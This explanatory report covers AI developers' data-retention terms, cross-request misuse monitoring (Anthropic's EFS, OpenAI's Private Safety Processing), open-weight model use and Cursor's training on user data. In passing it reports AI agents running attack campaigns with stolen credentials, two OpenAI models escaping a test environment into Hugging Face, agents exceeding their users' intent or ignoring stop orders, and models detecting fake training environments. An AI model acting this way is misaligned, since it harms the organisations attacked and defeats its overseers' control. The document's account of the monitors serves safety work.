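Hospitals, schools and companies buy AI systems for their staff under business contracts, which by default keep the text out of training. The contracts differ in how long the developer keeps the text and who can look at it. A developer that cannot train on a session might still notice someone misusing the model or an agent doing things nobody asked for.

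### Three promises in a business contract

Suppose a bank uses an AI agent to match incoming payments to unpaid invoices. Its contract with the developer may include a promise not to train on the agent's sessions, but the developer could still store them. A separate clause on limited retention requires the developer to delete the text, commonly after 30 days. Until then, the developer's software, and in some cases its staff, can examine the text. Under zero data retention (ZDR), the developer doesn't keep the text even for that period, with some exceptions.

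Buyers easily confuse these three promises. Two are standard, but zero data retention (ZDR) requires special approval. OpenAI has not trained on API customers' text by default since March 2023. OpenAI and Anthropic decide which customers can have ZDR, and OpenAI holds those customers responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies.

OpenAI also offers Modified Abuse Monitoring, which, like ZDR, keeps the customer's text out of the logs that OpenAI uses to detect abuse. Unlike ZDR, it still lets the customer use features that store text. For example, OpenAI's Responses API normally saves each response for at least 30 days so that the customer's software can refer back to it. ZDR turns this off, even if the software sends a request to save the response.

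If the bank decided next year to share its past sessions for training, the developer would have at most the last month's sessions under ordinary retention and none under zero data retention. It could train on the rest only if the bank had kept its own copies.

### What zero data retention leaves out

Some exceptions to ZDR come from the law. OpenAI scans uploaded images for child sexual abuse material, which US law requires it to report, and keeps any flagged images so that staff can review them. Anthropic may keep its safety classifiers' results under ZDR, and may also keep text when the law requires it or to combat misuse.

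Other gaps arise because ZDR covers only some of a developer's products. At Anthropic, it covers eligible APIs and Claude Code, but ordinary retention rules still apply to Claude's business chat application. If a bank employee fixed a program in Claude Code under ZDR and then asked about it in the chat application, Anthropic would store the question and the answer.

ZDR also does not cover features that need storage. Even when a customer has ZDR switched on, OpenAI may store what passes through its interfaces for saved conversations, uploaded files, hosted agents and searchable document collections. Anthropic keeps files uploaded through its Files API until the customer deletes them.

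These exceptions matter for agents that improve through use, because an agent's notes have to be stored somewhere. If the bank uses the developer's storage, the developer holds part of what the agent has learned, although it isn't allowed to train on it. If the bank requires ZDR throughout, it has to keep the notes on its own systems. The developer then processes the notes whenever the agent loads them into its context, but keeps no copy.

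Temporary caches are less important. To save computing time, OpenAI can store the encrypted intermediate results of reading a prompt for up to 24 hours on the machine that computed them. Anthropic can keep the answer format a customer has specified for the same length of time, without the content of the prompts or answers. Outside services are a larger gap, because if the bank's agent searches the web or calls another company's tool, the company providing that service may store whatever the agent sends it.

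### Buying the model through a cloud company

A bank can also buy Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, often because it already keeps its data with one of them. This can change which company holds the text. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Amazon and Google each hold the text retained through their own platforms, Bedrock and Agent Platform, even under the retention rule for Anthropic's most capable models.

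The cloud company that sells access to a model does not always hold the retained data. Amazon also sells a service called Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic handles the retained data under the same controls as for its direct customers. Two banks could therefore both tell a regulator that they use Claude through Amazon, even though Amazon holds one bank's transcripts and Anthropic holds the other's. In Microsoft's Foundry, customers set retention separately for each Azure subscription, so a bank with ZDR needs a second subscription to use a model that requires retention.

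Buying access to a model through a cloud company puts that company between the developer and the customer's text, but it did not exempt customers from Anthropic's 2026 retention rule. Anthropic's *Covered Models* explains that the policies "follow the model" onto every platform that offers it.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30-day data retention for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The two models share one underlying model, but Fable is generally available and has additional safeguards, particularly against misuse in cyberattacks and biology, while only approved partners can use Mythos. The rule also covers later models that Anthropic designates as similarly capable, and Anthropic added Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November.

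Nothing changed for consumers or for businesses with ordinary retention, because Anthropic already stored their text. Businesses with zero data retention had to give it up wherever they wanted to use the new models, but could keep it for older ones.

Anthropic's reason was that the safety checks compatible with ZDR look at each request separately, while some misuse is visible only across many requests. Someone might send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, or run an espionage or extortion campaign in which most of the steps look harmless. OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, described the same problem to Axios, saying that a question about weaknesses in a company's software might mean little until someone saw it next to a later question about remote access.

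A case that Anthropic published in September supports this reasoning. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions, much as an ordinary coding agent keeps a notes file. A check that discarded each request after examining it would have had difficulty connecting the theft of a password with its later use.

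By default, Anthropic's staff could not read the stored text. If the safety software flagged a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers could open it, and the system recorded each access in a log they could not alter. Anthropic deleted the text after 30 days unless the software had flagged it or the law required longer storage. Anthropic also said it would not train on the text.

Many customers, especially in regulated industries, still found the rule hard to accept. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives their reasons. A company that lets a new supplier store sensitive data may have to notify its own customers, change contracts and arrange audits. Some businesses also have strict rules about who may see material such as privileged legal documents or drug safety reports. A promise that only a few approved people at Anthropic would see this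 material did not solve that problem, because none of them worked for the customer.

In an August risk report, Anthropic had predicted that the rule would be unpopular and would endanger its business, especially if competitors did not adopt a similar one. But it called the rule essential for detecting attacks that span several requests.

### OpenAI's alternative and Anthropic's change of course

OpenAI did not follow, and on 19 August it previewed Private Safety Processing, which it presented as a way to look for patterns across requests while still offering zero data retention. The day before, OpenAI had announced that it was pausing work on its most powerful unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* links the pause to an incident in which two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers host AI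 models.

Anthropic and OpenAI agreed that a monitor needs to see more than one request, but disagreed about who should hold the evidence. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, told the Chinese trade publication CBINEWS (*OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用*, 2026) that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the supplier to hold only the alert.

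Within two weeks, Anthropic had mostly adopted the same position. On 1 September it announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which lets customers store the text in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic said it had developed the system with more than 100 customers, including all the US banks that regulators class as important to the global financial system. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses, which gave it a commercial reason to make the change.

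Until EFS was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable under ZDR after all. For those customers, it kept checking individual requests but temporarily gave up the monitoring across requests that it had called essential. It limited the exception mainly to applications that a company runs for its own internal business, where strangers have less opportunity to misuse the model. Some risk remained, because Anthropic had also warned that attackers were stealing business customers' credentials.

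Anthropic opened a public beta of EFS on 23 November. Customers must still keep prompts and responses for 30 days, but on their own cloud services, as Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, so "zero" refers only to what Anthropic keeps. A bank that used to delete its agents' sessions will have to store them for 30 days if it uses EFS.

OpenAI had promised to begin rolling out Private Safety Processing in September and to publish a technical white paper. The rollout began that month, according to *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. By November, OpenAI's API documentation listed the system as an option under ZDR and referred customers to the white paper.

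### Where the text goes

Each arrangement leaves a different amount of information with the developer.

| Arrangement | Who stores the text | Who holds the keys | What the monitor reads | What the developer receives | May the developer train on the text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day rule | Anthropic or, on Bedrock and Google Cloud, the cloud company | The company storing it, with customer keys as an option for some | Up to 30 days of prompts and answers | The text, when Anthropic stores it | No, unless the customer gives permission |
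| EFS with customer storage | The customer | The customer | Stored prompts and answers, across sessions and accounts | An alert without the text | No, for either models or classifiers |
| Private Safety Processing with customer storage | The customer | The customer | Related prompts and answers | The alert's category and severity | No, unless the customer opts in |
| Private Safety Processing with OpenAI storage | OpenAI | The customer, according to OpenAI's August preview | Related prompts and answers | The alert's category and severity | No, unless the customer opts in |

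Under EFS, the bank's agent sends a request to Claude, and a classifier checks that request as usual. After Claude answers, the prompt and the answer go to the bank's storage, encrypted with the bank's key. Anthropic says that neither it nor the cloud company keeps a copy after the transfer. Monitoring software then scans the stored text at intervals for activity such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, or the use of stolen credentials. It can also detect an agent that goes beyond what its user intended, for example by exploiting a flaw to get into an internal database.

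If the software finds such a pattern, it creates a "Safety Case" for the bank's security team. The case contains no prompts or responses, but the bank can look up the originals. Anthropic also gets an alert, though its head of safeguards for these models, Jon Turow, told Metz that the company cannot open the related data. The bank has to investigate, so it needs people who can handle the alerts. Customer storage, customer keys and fully automated review are separate options, and a customer must choose all three to get the full arrangement in the table.

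On Bedrock and Google Cloud, the cloud company runs the monitoring software, and the whole process stays within its systems. Anthropic therefore has less direct access to the text than when it sells Claude itself. Microsoft's Foundry did not yet support EFS when the beta opened.

The bank can check part of this itself. The files are in its own account, it controls the keys, and its audit log can show when the monitoring software read the files, but not what the software did with the text after decrypting it. For that, the bank relies on Anthropic, or on Amazon or Google where they run the software. It also has to take Anthropic's word that nobody uses the text to train a model or a classifier.

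OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar approach, Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems read related requests together to check for repeated attempts to defeat safeguards, coordination between accounts, and agents that keep acting after being told to stop. The customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI sees only its category and severity, which it uses to decide whether to act against the account.

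Suppose the bank's security team asks an agent to look for weaknesses in the bank's own payment system, and the monitor reports a severe cyber risk. OpenAI would have to decide how to respond without reading the sessions to find out whether the work was legitimate. The bank could choose to share them as part of an appeal, but OpenAI's staff would then see text they could not otherwise have opened. OpenAI's preview did not explain how the system would handle false alarms. Neither company's announcement gave figures for how much misuse its monitor catches or how often it is wrong.

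OpenAI's ZDR also has more conditions than the preview suggested. In its API documentation, OpenAI reserves the right to make particular models ineligible for ZDR for specific customers after notifying them in writing, so a customer with ZDR today has no guarantee of getting it for every future model. Under one alternative, Private Retention with Private Safety Processing, OpenAI stores encrypted logs on its own infrastructure and excludes them from human review unless the law requires it. Under another, Safety Retention, its staff may read content that its classifiers have flagged. OpenAI can use Safety Retention when it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks.

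Gogia considered the design entirely feasible, because security companies have worked with indirect signals for a generation. He thought verification was the harder problem. He also pointed out that a system cannot detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information. Under these arrangements, the customer stores most of that information and takes on much of the work of investigating what happened.

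### Private inference

Encryption can protect the bank's prompt on its way to OpenAI and in storage, but the computer running the model normally has to decrypt the prompt to answer it, even under ZDR. For that short time, the bank depends on OpenAI's promise and internal controls.

OpenAI wants to close this gap with Private Inference, which uses confidential computing. The hardware isolates the calculation and keeps its memory encrypted, so the machine's operators can't read it. Before sending a prompt, the customer's software can request an attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about the program it is running. If that isn't the program the customer has agreed to trust, the software can withhold the prompt.

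OpenAI presented the system on 29 September and announced on 25 November that it had begun tests with a small group of business customers. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, reports that OpenAI is adding computing capacity for a wider launch but has not set a date. *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that OpenAI has not disclosed which customers are taking part, how it has implemented the system or what it will charge.

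If the attestation works as intended, customers will depend less on OpenAI's word that it does not read or keep their prompts. With Private Inference, they could check that the hardware is running a program that prevents OpenAI from reading their prompts. They would still have to trust the hardware's maker and whoever has examined the program. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk for the USENIX security conference, Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on this kind of infrastructure, lists several unsolved problems. For example, each software update changes the program that customers have agreed to trust, and engineers may need to find out what caused an incident without seeing the data.

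OpenAI already excludes business text from training by default, so Private Inference does not remove any more of it. Offering Private Inference to consumers would have a much larger effect, because their chats are the main source of conversations OpenAI may train on. The test covers only businesses, though the employee leading the project, whom Faisal identifies only as Shekar, called it a first step towards "private intelligence for everyone".

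### What a developer can learn from an alert

Monitoring lets developers detect some of the misuse and model misbehaviour that ZDR would otherwise hide from them. If alerts show that agents at several banks have started to break into databases they were not supposed to use, the developer can learn that the model has a problem. It can then restrict an account, tighten a safeguard, or try to reproduce the behaviour in its own tests. Under the older form of ZDR, it might have noticed only cases in which a single request looked suspicious.

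But an alert contains far too little information to replace the transcript. Suppose OpenAI used 20 categories and five levels of severity. Each alert could then take one of 100 values, which is less than seven bits of information, or about one typed character. The session that triggered it might run to tens of thousands of words. Training the agent to correct its behavior would require information about what it was asked to do, what it tried, and where it should have stopped.

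EFS also bars Anthropic from training its classifiers on the stored text, although it can train them on flagged consumer chats. A new form of attack could appear first in a bank's storage, and the monitor could miss it. The bank's security team might find the attack later, but Anthropic could not learn from it unless the bank told the company.

The monitors also check only for harm. Suppose the bank's agent discovers that one large customer always pays several invoices together and rounds the total, writes this down, and from then on matches those payments in seconds. Nothing here should trigger an alert, so the developer doesn't learn that the agent has improved, or how. The same would be true of most of what an agent learns in ordinary work.

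One of Pope's conditions for a repeat of the human leap was that an agent run entirely without outside supervision. An agent under EFS or Private Safety Processing doesn't meet that condition, because the developer or the bank can intervene if it seriously misbehaves. But no transcript of its work goes back to the developer for training, so whatever the agent learns stays with the bank unless the bank decides to share it.

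## Open-weight models run by others

Whether the developer of an open-weight model can see how it is used depends on who runs it. Anyone with suitable hardware can download the model and run it, and the developer may then receive nothing, not even the alert that OpenAI receives under Private Safety Processing. Many customers still use such models through the developer's own service, and the developer receives their transcripts as usual.

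### Three ways to run the same model

Suppose the online shop wants to use V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model from DeepSeek, for its next bug fix. It can buy access from DeepSeek, whose computers then process the request, the files and the answers, as Anthropic's would if the shop used Claude. If the programmer uses DeepSeek's consumer app and has left training on, DeepSeek can train on the session even though the model's weights are public.

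The shop could instead buy access to the same model from an independent host, a company that has copied the weights onto its own servers. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ pazarında Çin rüzgarı sürüyor*, a Turkish article from around the end of November 2026, reports that more than 40 providers offered the latest version of V4.1 Flash on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes each customer's request to a company running the chosen model. The host can read the text and, depending on its terms, might store it or train its own model on it. DeepSeek gets no transcript unless it is the provider that serves the request.

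People who test AI models use independent hosts to keep private test questions from the developers. If a developer obtained the questions, the questions could end up in its training data, and later scores would mean little. According to *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, the evaluation organisation METR, the research institute Epoch AI and the people behind a test called WeirdML are all careful to run Chinese open models through third-party providers.

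The shop could also run V4.1 Flash on its own hardware. No outside company would see the text, and the shop would decide whether to keep a log. Some customers rent a machine from a cloud company but install and operate the model themselves, which gives them nearly the same control.

DeepSeek receives nothing whether the shop uses an independent host or its own server. The choice matters a lot for preventing misuse, though, because a host can scan requests for signs of an attack and close the customer's account. Nobody outside the shop can do this on the shop's own server.

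Published figures rarely separate use of the developer's own service from use of independent hosts. The best indirect evidence is in *The Current State of AI Tokenomics*, where Walker, OpenRouter's Head of Insights, reports that providers headquartered in the United States serve 44 per cent of the tokens on Chinese-built models. Those providers are presumably not the Chinese developers, so the developers receive no transcripts of that use unless a host passes them on. The other 56 per cent is split in unknown proportions between the developers' own services and hosts in other countries.

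### The OpenRouter study

In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) studied more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, mainly from November 2024 to November 2025. They worked for OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. They had no text from prompts or answers, only a record of each request showing the time, the model, the company running it, the number of tokens, and whether the model had called a tool.

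The findings about what people used the models for rely on labels that OpenRouter produced from about 0.25 per cent of prompts and answers. OpenRouter offers lower prices to users who agree to this kind of analysis. A Google classifier assigned each sampled prompt a subject, such as programming or translation, based on up to its first 1,000 characters. The labels begin in May 2025, so these findings cover a shorter period than those about models.

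Open-weight models processed about a third of the tokens by late 2025. Over the year they averaged about 27 per cent, split almost equally between models from China and from elsewhere. The Chinese models' share had grown much faster, from 1.2 per cent of all tokens in one week of late 2024 to nearly 30 per cent in some weeks of 2025. Use rose when developers released strong models such as DeepSeek V3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, and it stayed up after the first weeks. Aubakirova and colleagues took this as a sign that customers were using the models for regular work, not just trying them out.

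Roleplay, which includes interactive stories, games and conversations with invented characters, made up about 52 per cent of open-weight tokens. Programming came second with 15 to 20 per cent. The researchers suggest that open models appeal to roleplayers partly because they often have fewer content restrictions. For Chinese open models, however, programming and technology together made up 39 per cent and roleplay 33 per cent.

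Programming grew from about 11 per cent of all tokens across open and closed models in early 2025 to more than half by the end of the period, and closed models handled most of it. So in 2025, at least on OpenRouter, most of the work in which an agent could build up useful notes about a company's code ran on closed models. Open models had the larger role in entertainment.

The study excludes models that people run on their own hardware, most business use, and everything that customers buy directly from a developer, including ChatGPT subscriptions. Leaving out models run on people's own hardware lowers the estimated share of open models, while leaving out direct purchases of closed models raises it. Suppose a routing platform carries 100 units of use, 60 of them on open models. If customers also buy 300 units directly from the developers of closed models and run 50 units of open models on their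 own machines, the open share of all use is 110 out of 450, or 24 per cent, compared with 60 per cent on the platform.

Self-hosting can also make trends on OpenRouter misleading. Models with fewer than 15 billion parameters lost share among the open models on OpenRouter during 2025. Aubakirova and colleagues point out that these are the models people most often run for themselves, so their total use may have grown while their share on OpenRouter fell.

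### The shift to open models in 2026

The researchers thought that the open share had settled at roughly 30 per cent, but it doubled within a year. According to Walker, open-weight models had around 60 per cent of OpenRouter's weekly tokens by about late September 2026, though only 26 per cent of spending. Tunguz (2026), in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, had calculated a share of 69 per cent in June, but he counted only tokens that the platform's data assigned to a named open or closed model. Total traffic grew even faster than the open share. Yicai Global reports in *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* that the platform processed 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November, about twice as many as the whole study covered.

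The change was sharper still at Vercel, whose AI Gateway connects business applications to models from many developers. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls* reports that open-weight models processed 11 per cent of the gateway's tokens in April, 29 per cent in June and 36 per cent in July. Kitson (2026), in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, reports 56 per cent for August. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that uses Vercel's data, reports more than 71 per cent for September.

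Much of this growth came from DeepSeek, which rose from under 1 per cent of Vercel's tokens in April to second place behind Anthropic in July. Such figures can change quickly when a few large customers switch models, and a new release could reverse the shift.

Spending suggests a smaller shift to open models than token counts do. Open models received less than 4 per cent of the money spent through Vercel's gateway in June and about 23 per cent in September. Customers still paid for closed models where they thought the extra quality was worth the money. Token counts also weight agents heavily, because an agent may reread the same long file at every step. On OpenRouter, software agents overtook people as the main source of tokens in February 2026. Walker says that much everyday work, including parts of coding tasks and individual agent steps, has moved to cheaper models. The kind of work that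 closed models dominated in 2025 has therefore begun to move to models that independent companies can host.

Consumers have not taken up Chinese models to the same extent as programmers. UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup*, which summarises a CNBC report, says that Chinese developers had 73 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens in the week to 3 December. It also cites an analysis by the Lowy Institute, an Australian research institute, in which US models had 81 per cent of the app download market in the third quarter. Neither figure separates open from closed models, but the contrast shows that OpenRouter, a platform for programmers, poorly represents other users.

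Mozilla goes too far when it says that open models power roughly a third of real-world AI use, because no source here measures what people run privately. Even Tunguz, who is enthusiastic about open models, described them as a fraction of all use.

### What surveys and downloads reveal about self-hosting

Surveys show that many programmers use open models, but not where those models run. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* describes a survey with Mozilla of 1,494 software developers who were adding AI to their applications in May 2026. Of these, 79 per cent used open models, 71 per cent used closed ones, and half used both. Only 51 per cent of those who used open models, or about 40 per cent of everyone surveyed, had them in a working product or service.

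The programmers' most common complaints about open models included the difficulty of deploying and updating them and the cost of infrastructure. A hosted service would take over most of that work, so the complaints suggest that many respondents ran the models themselves. But the survey did not separate these respondents from those who used a host, and it counted programmers rather than measuring how much work the models did.

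Runpod, a company that rents out processors, has data on customers who run their own models on its machines. BriefGlance's *AI's Reality Check* reports that the Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba have overtaken Meta's Llama as the most widely deployed language models on Runpod. The ranking doesn't measure how much anyone uses the models, and it leaves out hardware that customers own.

Downloads are easier to count. Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by the end of 2025, and Chinese models made up 41 per cent of downloads over the previous year (Hugging Face, 2026). But one download might serve a whole hospital for a year, or somebody might try the model once and delete it. Automated systems also download the same small models repeatedly. About half of the models had fewer than 200 downloads each, while the 200 most downloaded models accounted for almost half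 of all downloads.

Most downloads are also of very small models. The median size in 2025 was 406 million parameters, about a twentieth the size of Qwen3-8B, itself small by current standards. Models of the median size can help search or label documents but would make poor coding agents. The mean was 20.8 billion parameters because a minority of users downloaded much larger models. Download counts therefore cannot measure how much capable agent work happens on private machines.

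### What users can add

The user of an open-weight model can change its weights directly, whereas a customer of a closed service can do so only through the developer. The simplest method is fine-tuning. The shop could collect its past bug fixes, remove those its programmers later undid, and train V4.1 Flash on the rest. It would have better evidence of which fixes worked than DeepSeek usually gets from a transcript, because it knows which ones lasted.

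Outsiders can improve an open-weight model without its developer's help, as Kleine Buening and colleagues did with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. Their gain of 2.6 points on AlpacaEval was modest, and they published their method, so Alibaba could learn from it. A bank that got a larger gain from its own payment records would have no reason to tell anyone. Hugging Face says that fine-tuning for a particular task often narrows the gap between small models and the best ones, but its report includes no measurements of this.

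Users can also merge models, combining the changes from separate fine-tuning runs without another full training run. If both runs started from the same base model, one common method calculates each weight as

merged weight = base + a × (first − base) + b × (second − base)

where a and b set how much of each change to keep. Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.56 in a version trained on code and 0.48 in one trained on legal documents. With a and b both at one half, the merged weight is 0.50 + 0.03 − 0.01, or 0.52. The result may have some of both skills, or the changes may interfere with each other, so the user has to test it.

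Hugging Face counts more than 113,000 models derived from Qwen, and over 200,000 if it includes every model whose creator added the Qwen tag. Alibaba can download and test these public models, but it may not know what data their creators used or what people do with them. It cannot inspect private versions, and nobody knows how many there are.

Without changing an open model's weights, a user can add a memory store and a scaffold, which can produce the same deployment-time gains as they do for a closed model. If a bank's agent uses an Anthropic model, Anthropic's computers process the notes in the memory store whenever the agent loads them, even under zero data retention. If the bank instead runs an open model on its own server, the notes stay on the bank's premises.

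Anyone who has a copy of an open-weight model can change its parameters by training it on data that the original developer will never see. This training might correct a fault or make it worse. It might also stop the model from refusing dangerous requests. Pope took comfort in the developers' control over GPT-4's parameters, but the developer of an open-weight model has no such control over other people's copies.

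### Copies that stay in use

A developer cannot recall an open-weight model or update the copies that other people hold. If OpenAI finds a serious fault in a model that only it runs, it can change the safeguards for every customer or stop serving the model. DeepSeek can publish a corrected version of V4.1 Flash and remove the old one from its website, but a shop that runs the model on its own server will keep using the old weights until it replaces them.

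Most users seem to move on quickly on their own. Hugging Face reports that interest in an open model usually peaks soon after release and that engagement lasts about six weeks on average. But some users stay on old versions. In the week DonanımHaber describes, the newest version of V4.1 Flash processed 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, while its predecessor still processed 13.5 trillion, which ranked it third among all models.

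### The gap between open and closed models

How much this private use matters depends partly on how capable the models are. If open models were five years behind closed ones, most private use would involve systems that closed-model developers had long since studied and surpassed.

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It compared models using its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. For each day, it found the most recent date on which the leading model had not been clearly better than the best open model released by that day. To allow for uncertainty, it recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted the open model as having caught up if it beat the earlier leader in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations.

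That is a generous standard. When Epoch AI instead required the open model to have the higher central estimate, the gap grew to six months. The average difference in score was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For example, Moonshot released the open model Kimi K2.6 three days before GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Kimi scored 151.6, slightly above GPT-5, which was released the previous August and scored 150.0, while GPT-5.5 scored 158.2.

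Even six months may underestimate how far open models trail closed ones. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder at improving scores on public ones. *How far behind are open models* finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though part of that difference may come from independent hosts that run the models less well than their developers would. Companies with closed models also do not always release their best systems. Epoch AI's research page *Open-weight models* gives later estimates of 6 to 7 months for cybersecurity and about 7 months for reasoning about furniture assembly.

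With a gap of this size, developers of closed models may see people use a new capability for a few months before others can run something similar privately. They can use what they learn to correct their own models, but those corrections do not change Kimi or DeepSeek unless their developers train on a closed model's outputs.

Open-weight models can already do serious harm. Epoch AI found that the open model GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update. No developer's monitoring would detect someone doing the same on private hardware.

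The largest open models need expensive servers, which still limits who can run them. But in August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of the leading systems within a year.

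## Agent software built by other companies

A closed model runs only on computers that its developer or a cloud company controls, but the developer may not learn how the work turned out. Many programmers use closed models through agent software that another company makes. The best-documented case is Cursor, a code editor whose maker also trains the model Composer. SpaceX bought the company in August 2026 and renamed the editor Grok Build on 30 November.

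### One bug fix, divided between two companies

Suppose the online shop's programmer opens Cursor, selects a Claude model and asks it to fix the double charge. If the programmer has let Cursor index the shop's code, the agent can search the index for the payment functions. According to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, the software uploads the code in small chunks and turns each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Cursor then discards the readable code but may keep the embeddings and the file names.

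Cursor's servers write the final prompt, which combines the programmer's request with Cursor's own instructions, some of the code and a list of tools, and send it to Anthropic as an API request. Claude replies with a tool call to read a file, Cursor's software reads the file, and the servers send a second request with the contents added. An agent that reads four files, runs the tests, makes one edit and runs the tests again needs eight requests if it takes one step at a time. Claude retains nothing between requests, so each one normally repeats the conversation so far, and the eighth contains nearly the whole session.

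Anthropic's computers therefore process much of the work, including the test results. The programmer then keeps nine of the eleven changed lines, rewrites the other two and closes the window. Cursor's editor can record this, but Anthropic doesn't receive it because none of these actions requires another request to Claude. If the programmer had switched to an OpenAI model halfway through, Anthropic would not have received the second half of the session either.

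| Part of the work | Cursor | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| The programmer's request | Receives it | Receives it inside a longer prompt |
| The shop's code | Can index all of it | Receives the passages the agent sends |
| Saved instructions and memories | Can store them | Receives them when the agent loads them |
| Test results | Receives them | Receives them if the agent sends them to Claude |
| Which edits the programmer kept | Can record them | Can tell only if a later request shows it |
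| Whether the fix lasted | Can tell if the programmer undoes it in Cursor | Normally cannot tell |

The shop keeps some of the best evidence. Its code reviews, customer complaints and code history would show that colleagues removed the fix two weeks later, and why. Cursor may never receive these records, and Anthropic almost certainly won't.

### What Cursor's privacy settings allow

Anthropic doesn't train on API requests by default, so it normally can't train on even the part of the session it receives. Cursor's use of customer data depends on a setting called Privacy Mode. Under the terms in force in June 2026, before the sale to SpaceX closed, Cursor did not train on a customer's data while the setting was on. It also had zero data retention agreements with the companies that supplied its models, though those companies could still run safety classifiers and store flagged conversations.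 Cursor either labelled models not covered by zero data retention or required a team's administrator to turn them on.

Cursor itself can store code even when Privacy Mode is on. Cursor explained in an email, which a customer posted under the title *Sharing code in new privacy mode*, that the newer version of the setting lets it store some code temporarily to run its features, while an older version ruled out any storage.

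With Privacy Mode off, Cursor could train on prompts, code and the user's actions in the editor. It could also share prompts and "limited telemetry" with the developer of the model the user had chosen, unless the account was created before 15 October 2025. Cursor did not list editor actions among the data it might share.

Companies get a more private default than individual users, as they do with chatbots. According to Cursor's *Privacy and data*, Privacy Mode is on by default for every member of a team, and an administrator can lock it. So work on a large company's code is less likely to be used to train anyone's model than work on a hobbyist's project.

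A customer can also connect Cursor to their own OpenAI account with an API key, but the requests still pass through Cursor's servers, which assemble the final prompt. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026), a customer's own key works for chat and agent requests but not for autocomplete, cloud agents or automatic choice of model.

### A training loop that belongs to the agent company

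Cursor trains Composer on real users' reactions because it finds a programmer's computer much easier to simulate than the programmer. A simulated user makes mistakes that a real one would not, and a model trained with one may learn to suit the simulation.

Even the user's computer is hard to copy well enough for training. In *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, a podcast from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, Federico Cassano of Cursor said that training environments must resemble a user's machine as closely as possible, partly because the model can sometimes tell that it is in a fake one. This is relevant to the claim that developers can train models for deployment with exercises they create themselves. Anthropic can create any number of broken payment systems for Claude to repair, but it would also have to invent the programmer's response, such as keeping nine lines of the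 repair and rewriting two.

Cursor's published gains from real users' feedback are modest. Slightly more of the model's edits survived, and users complained slightly less often. Its response time fell by 10.3 per cent, according to a summary on the programming site daily.dev. Cursor measured all of these itself, on one version of the model. The figures are evidence that feedback from live use can improve an agent, but they don't show that a developer without it would fall far behind.

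Cursor built Composer 2 on Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K2.5, according to UA.News' *Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*, which cites a CNBC story. Cursor did not have to train a large model from scratch because Moonshot had already paid for the early training, and it kept what it learned from its own users. Cursor has since told two committees of the US House of Representatives that it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models.

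The next version, Composer 2.5, was competitive with much more expensive agents. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports tests by the company Artificial Analysis in which Composer 2.5 took an average of 6.7 minutes per task in Cursor's command-line tool, compared with 8.8 minutes for Claude Code using Claude Opus 4.8 at a medium setting. Composer's faster mode cost 44 cents per task, against $4.14 for Claude Code using the older Opus 4.7 at its highest setting. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of user data, because the models also differ in size, price and design. But the results give programmers a reason to choose Cursor's own model, and each programmer who does so takes sessions away from Anthropic and OpenAI.

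Cursor soon used the data to train a general model as well. It trained Grok 4.5 jointly with SpaceX's AI division, using trillions of tokens recording how programmers and agents work with code and tools. SpaceX released the model on 8 July and presented it as a tool for coding and other agent work, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The joint training had started well before SpaceX owned Cursor. SpaceX said in a June statement, quoted by Fortune (2026), that the training had been going on for "the past few months".

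A programmer who selected Claude but left Privacy Mode off could thus have contributed code and editing decisions to the training of a rival model. If the programmer corrected a mistake by the agent, the correction might help Grok avoid the same mistake, but Anthropic could not use it to improve Claude. The company training Grok would decide which behaviour to reward.

### The sale to SpaceX and OpenAI's threatened exit

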